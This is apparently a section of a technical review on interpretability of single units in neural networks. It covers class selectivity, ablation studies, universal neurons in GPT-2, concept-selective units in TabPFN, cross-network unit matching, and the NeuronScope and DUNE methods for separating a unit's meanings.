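It is tempting to concentrate on units that respond clearly to one thing. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether these are the units that matter most to an image classifier. They measured each unit's *class selectivity*,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. The result is 1 for a unit that is active for only one class and 0 for a unit that is equally active for all of them.

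They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In convolutional networks, they treated each *feature map*, a grid of activations that share the same weights, as one unit. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In a network trained on small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this relationship came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

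Class selectivity is a narrow measure. If a unit in a ten-class network has an activation of 10 for five classes and 0 for the rest, its selectivity is only 0.38, although it separates the two groups perfectly. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which also reflects information about several classes, and got similar results. They did not measure selectivity for features that appear in many classes, such as wheels or fur, and they note that their findings may not extend to these.

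Overall accuracy can also hide a unit's importance. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on two classes out of 1,000, overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit barely changed overall accuracy but often significantly lowered accuracy on a few classes. A unit's selectivity was a reasonably good guide to its importance for specific classes.

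A unit with a backup looks unimportant when it is removed alone. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study whose tests on one unit at a time agreed with Morcos and colleagues. Removing several units together, however, gave signs that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

Removing units from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that discouraged class selectivity. This is a better test of whether selectivity helps a network learn, but it is less useful for finding out what a particular unit does in an existing network.

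Selectivity is a poor way to find the units that matter to a network overall. Arora and colleagues ranked units by their estimated effect on one behaviour, which avoids averaging over unrelated tasks. Their completeness measure can also detect backup units, which take over when others are removed.

### How common are units with clear meanings?

Some units have fairly clear meanings. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found units that respond to particular languages, including one that is active on French text. de Varda and colleagues list others that respond to punctuation, a programming language or the emotional tone of a passage.

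The best-known biological examples are *concept cells* in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported that some neurons there fire for one person or object in different formats, such as photographs and a written name. These responses are much more abstract than a preference for a shape or colour. But researchers can show a patient only a small sample of the people and objects the patient knows, so a cell that responds to one person in the experiment may also respond to others not shown.

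Several studies give a rough idea of how common clear units are in artificial networks. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They correlated the activations of every unit in one model with those of every unit in another over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of units were *universal*, meaning that units in the other models were consistently active on the same inputs. These universal units usually had clear interpretations. The researchers also identified some units' effects on the model, such as switching off an attention head or making the next-token prediction more or less certain.

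*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal units appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and more than 80% of them were still universal at later stages. Removing them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

Clear units seem to be rare in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, gave it the records of emergency patients and tested its units against up to 660 categories of diagnosis. They measured a unit's *saliency* for a diagnosis, which is the normalised mutual information between the unit's activation and the diagnosis. The unit's selectivity for that diagnosis was its share of the unit's total saliency:

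selectivity = saliency for this diagnosis / sum of saliencies for all diagnoses.

Fewer than 1% of units had both saliency and selectivity significantly above chance. One of them, in the first layer, responded to disorders of fluid and salt balance. Another, near the end of the network, responded to diseases of the circulatory system in general.

Even the most selective units in TabPFN respond to several things. Knauer and Rodner (2026) found no selectivity above 0.73 in an earlier study, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, which used a related measure. They concluded that they had not found anything like a "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother.

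| Study | Model | Which units it counted | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT-2 | Units that recur in separately trained models | 1% to 5% |
| Knauer and colleagues | TabPFN | Units significantly salient and selective for a diagnosis | Under 1% |
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Units whose description scored at least 0.8 | About 0.3% |

The three studies counted different things, and none directly measured how many units have exactly one meaning. A unit may be clear but unique to one model, or track something missing from a list of diagnoses. Still, based on these figures, a unit picked at random seems unlikely to be easy to interpret.

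Units chosen for their role in a task may be much easier to understand than units chosen at random. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports this in language models with unusually sparse connections, where units in the circuits that the researchers isolated were often very easy to understand, while randomly chosen units were generally much less so.

### Matching units across networks

If unit axes were arbitrary, separately trained networks would have no reason to develop similar units, even if they represented the same information. Many comparisons between networks can't test this because they ignore rotations. Suppose s and c are independent and each has a variance of 1, and three networks have these units:

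| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Average correlation with the first network's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | s | c | 1 |
| Second | c | s | 1 |
| Third | (s + c)/√2 | (s − c)/√2 | 0.71 |

The distance between any two inputs is the same in all three state spaces, so a comparison based on distances can't distinguish the networks. Matching each unit in the first network with its closest match in each of the others shows that the second network has the same units in a different order, while the third has different units.

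*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) extended this kind of matching to networks of different sizes by splitting a unit's match between several partners. If each unit were simply paired with its most similar partner, a very large network would look similar to almost any other, because it would contain some match for every unit. With their method, Khosla and Williams found that single-unit responses matched more closely than chance in the deep layers of both artificial and biological networks.

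The residual stream is a harder test because its axes are arbitrary in principle. De Varda and colleagues found a small but consistent advantage for the original axes there. The advantage was about the same size for two Pythia models that shared a design as for models from different families. They also trained linear readouts for grammar, emotion and the senses. In every model, the readouts' weights were concentrated on fewer units with the original axes than after random rotations.

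De Varda and colleagues suggest that a coordinate of the residual stream might inherit a preference from the few MLP units that contribute most to it. This would connect the weak preference in the stream to the privileged basis inside the MLP block, but they did not test it. Axes are much closer to the best possible match in vision networks and in sensory areas of the brain. Language may require the same units to carry more kinds of information.

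A unit that recurs across networks does not necessarily have a single meaning, because two networks could develop the same polysemantic unit. A unit can also be meaningful without a counterpart in another network.

### Separating a unit's meanings

Two methods from 2026 start from the original unit and are designed to separate its meanings. NeuronScope separates them in words, while DUNE splits the unit itself into parts.

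#### Several descriptions for one unit

NeuronScope, from Liu and colleagues, begins with text that activates a unit strongly. A language model writes a broad description of the text and splits it into simple conditions, such as "active on the symbol # in code". A clustering program groups conditions with similar wording and chooses one from each group as a description. A language model then revises each description for up to five rounds. In each round it proposes eight new versions, and NeuronScope keeps the one that best predicts the unit's activation.

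Revision accounts for 0.05 to 0.10 of the average correlations of 0.39 to 0.66 mentioned earlier. The units had about 4.5 to 5.5 descriptions each in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

These counts may overstate the number of separate meanings. One Llama unit has three descriptions: the town name "Rolla", names of towns known for an institution or event, and names of any populated place, which includes the other two. For another unit, all six descriptions concern computer code. The study also compared its scores only with scores from NeuronScope without the revision step, so the scores don't show that several descriptions predict activations better than one good description would.

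#### Splitting a unit without changing the network

DUNE ("disentangling units with no error"), from Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), makes use of the fact that different inputs can activate a unit through different connections. Before any nonlinear function, a unit's activation is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer. Suppose a unit computes

a = 2q₁ + 4q₂ + q₃.

If images of dogs activate it mainly through q₁ and images of the ocean activate it mainly through q₂, DUNE can replace it with two subunits:

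dog subunit = 2q₁ + 0.5q₃ and ocean subunit = 4q₂ + 0.5q₃.

| Image | q₁, q₂, q₃ | Original unit | Dog subunit | Ocean subunit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4, 0, 1 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Ocean | 0, 2, 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 8.5 |

The subunits respond differently to the two images, even though the original unit's activation is the same for both. The subunits' activations always add up to the original activation, so the rest of the network behaves as before.

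To find the subunits, DUNE collects the inputs that activate a unit most and lists how much each connection contributes to each activation. It groups inputs with similar lists, and each group defines a subunit. If a connection is much more important to one group than to the others, DUNE assigns it to that group's subunit. The subunits share the remaining connections equally. The method doesn't need labels or an extra model.

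Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE against several SAEs on the final layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer. One score measured how similar a unit's top images were to one another. A second measured how well a single concept predicted the unit's activation across all images, including those that activated it only weakly. They also used the reconstructed activations to classify images.

| Representation | Similarity of top images | Prediction from one concept | Classification accuracy |
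|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% |

DUNE made the units much easier to interpret without reducing accuracy. Its lead over the Archetypal SAE on the second score is only slightly larger than the variation between DUNE's own runs. When language models that can view images judged the top images, DUNE ranked second to a simpler decomposition method, but that method reduced accuracy to 78.3%.

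The subunits were also useful for changing a model's output. In a model that writes captions for images, the researchers suppressed the subunits associated with an object, such as a cake. At several rates of removing the object from the caption, this preserved more of the remaining text than suppressing the original units or SAE features did.

DUNE has some drawbacks. It treats each unit separately, so subunits from different units may respond to the same thing. Many subunits are weakly active at any time, and some are negative, which makes them harder to interpret than sparse features. DUNE also doesn't yet work on attention heads.

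Each DUNE subunit is a direction in the previous layer's state space. The method starts with a single unit but separates its meanings by analysing the population that feeds into it.

### How to choose

The choice between units and populations depends first on the layer. Single units are a sensible starting point inside an MLP block, or in any layer that applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. In the residual stream or a block's outputs, directions are usually better. If the layer is unfamiliar, comparing its unit axes with randomly rotated ones will show whether the unit axes are more useful for the question being studied.

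The number of units that carry the effect also matters. A researcher can rank units by attribution, build circuits of increasing size, and plot their faithfulness and completeness. If a few hundred units are enough, it is practical to inspect the most important ones and change them one at a time. If the scores are still improving after tens of thousands, a few directions may describe the same behaviour more simply. Some quantities have to be described at the population level even when few components carry them. For instance, Claude represents the number of characters in a line along a curve, and no single feature shows its shape.

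Studying single units also doesn't require training an extra model, and ranking them with RelP takes one backward pass per example. Training an SAE may take billions of activation vectors, and a researcher who wants to follow a network through training may need a new SAE at each stage. This advantage matters much less when someone has already published a good SAE for the right model and layer, as was the case for Llama in Arora and colleagues' study.

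An extra model such as an SAE also adds reconstruction error, which the original units don't have and which may affect the behaviour under study. Arora and colleagues allowed their SAE circuits to include this error as a component, which can make a circuit more faithful but adds a part that nobody can interpret. An SAE is worth using if it produces clearly smaller circuits or more understandable features, and if its error is small compared with the effect under study. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new method of this kind with the MLP units themselves, a comparison that recent circuit studies have often left out.
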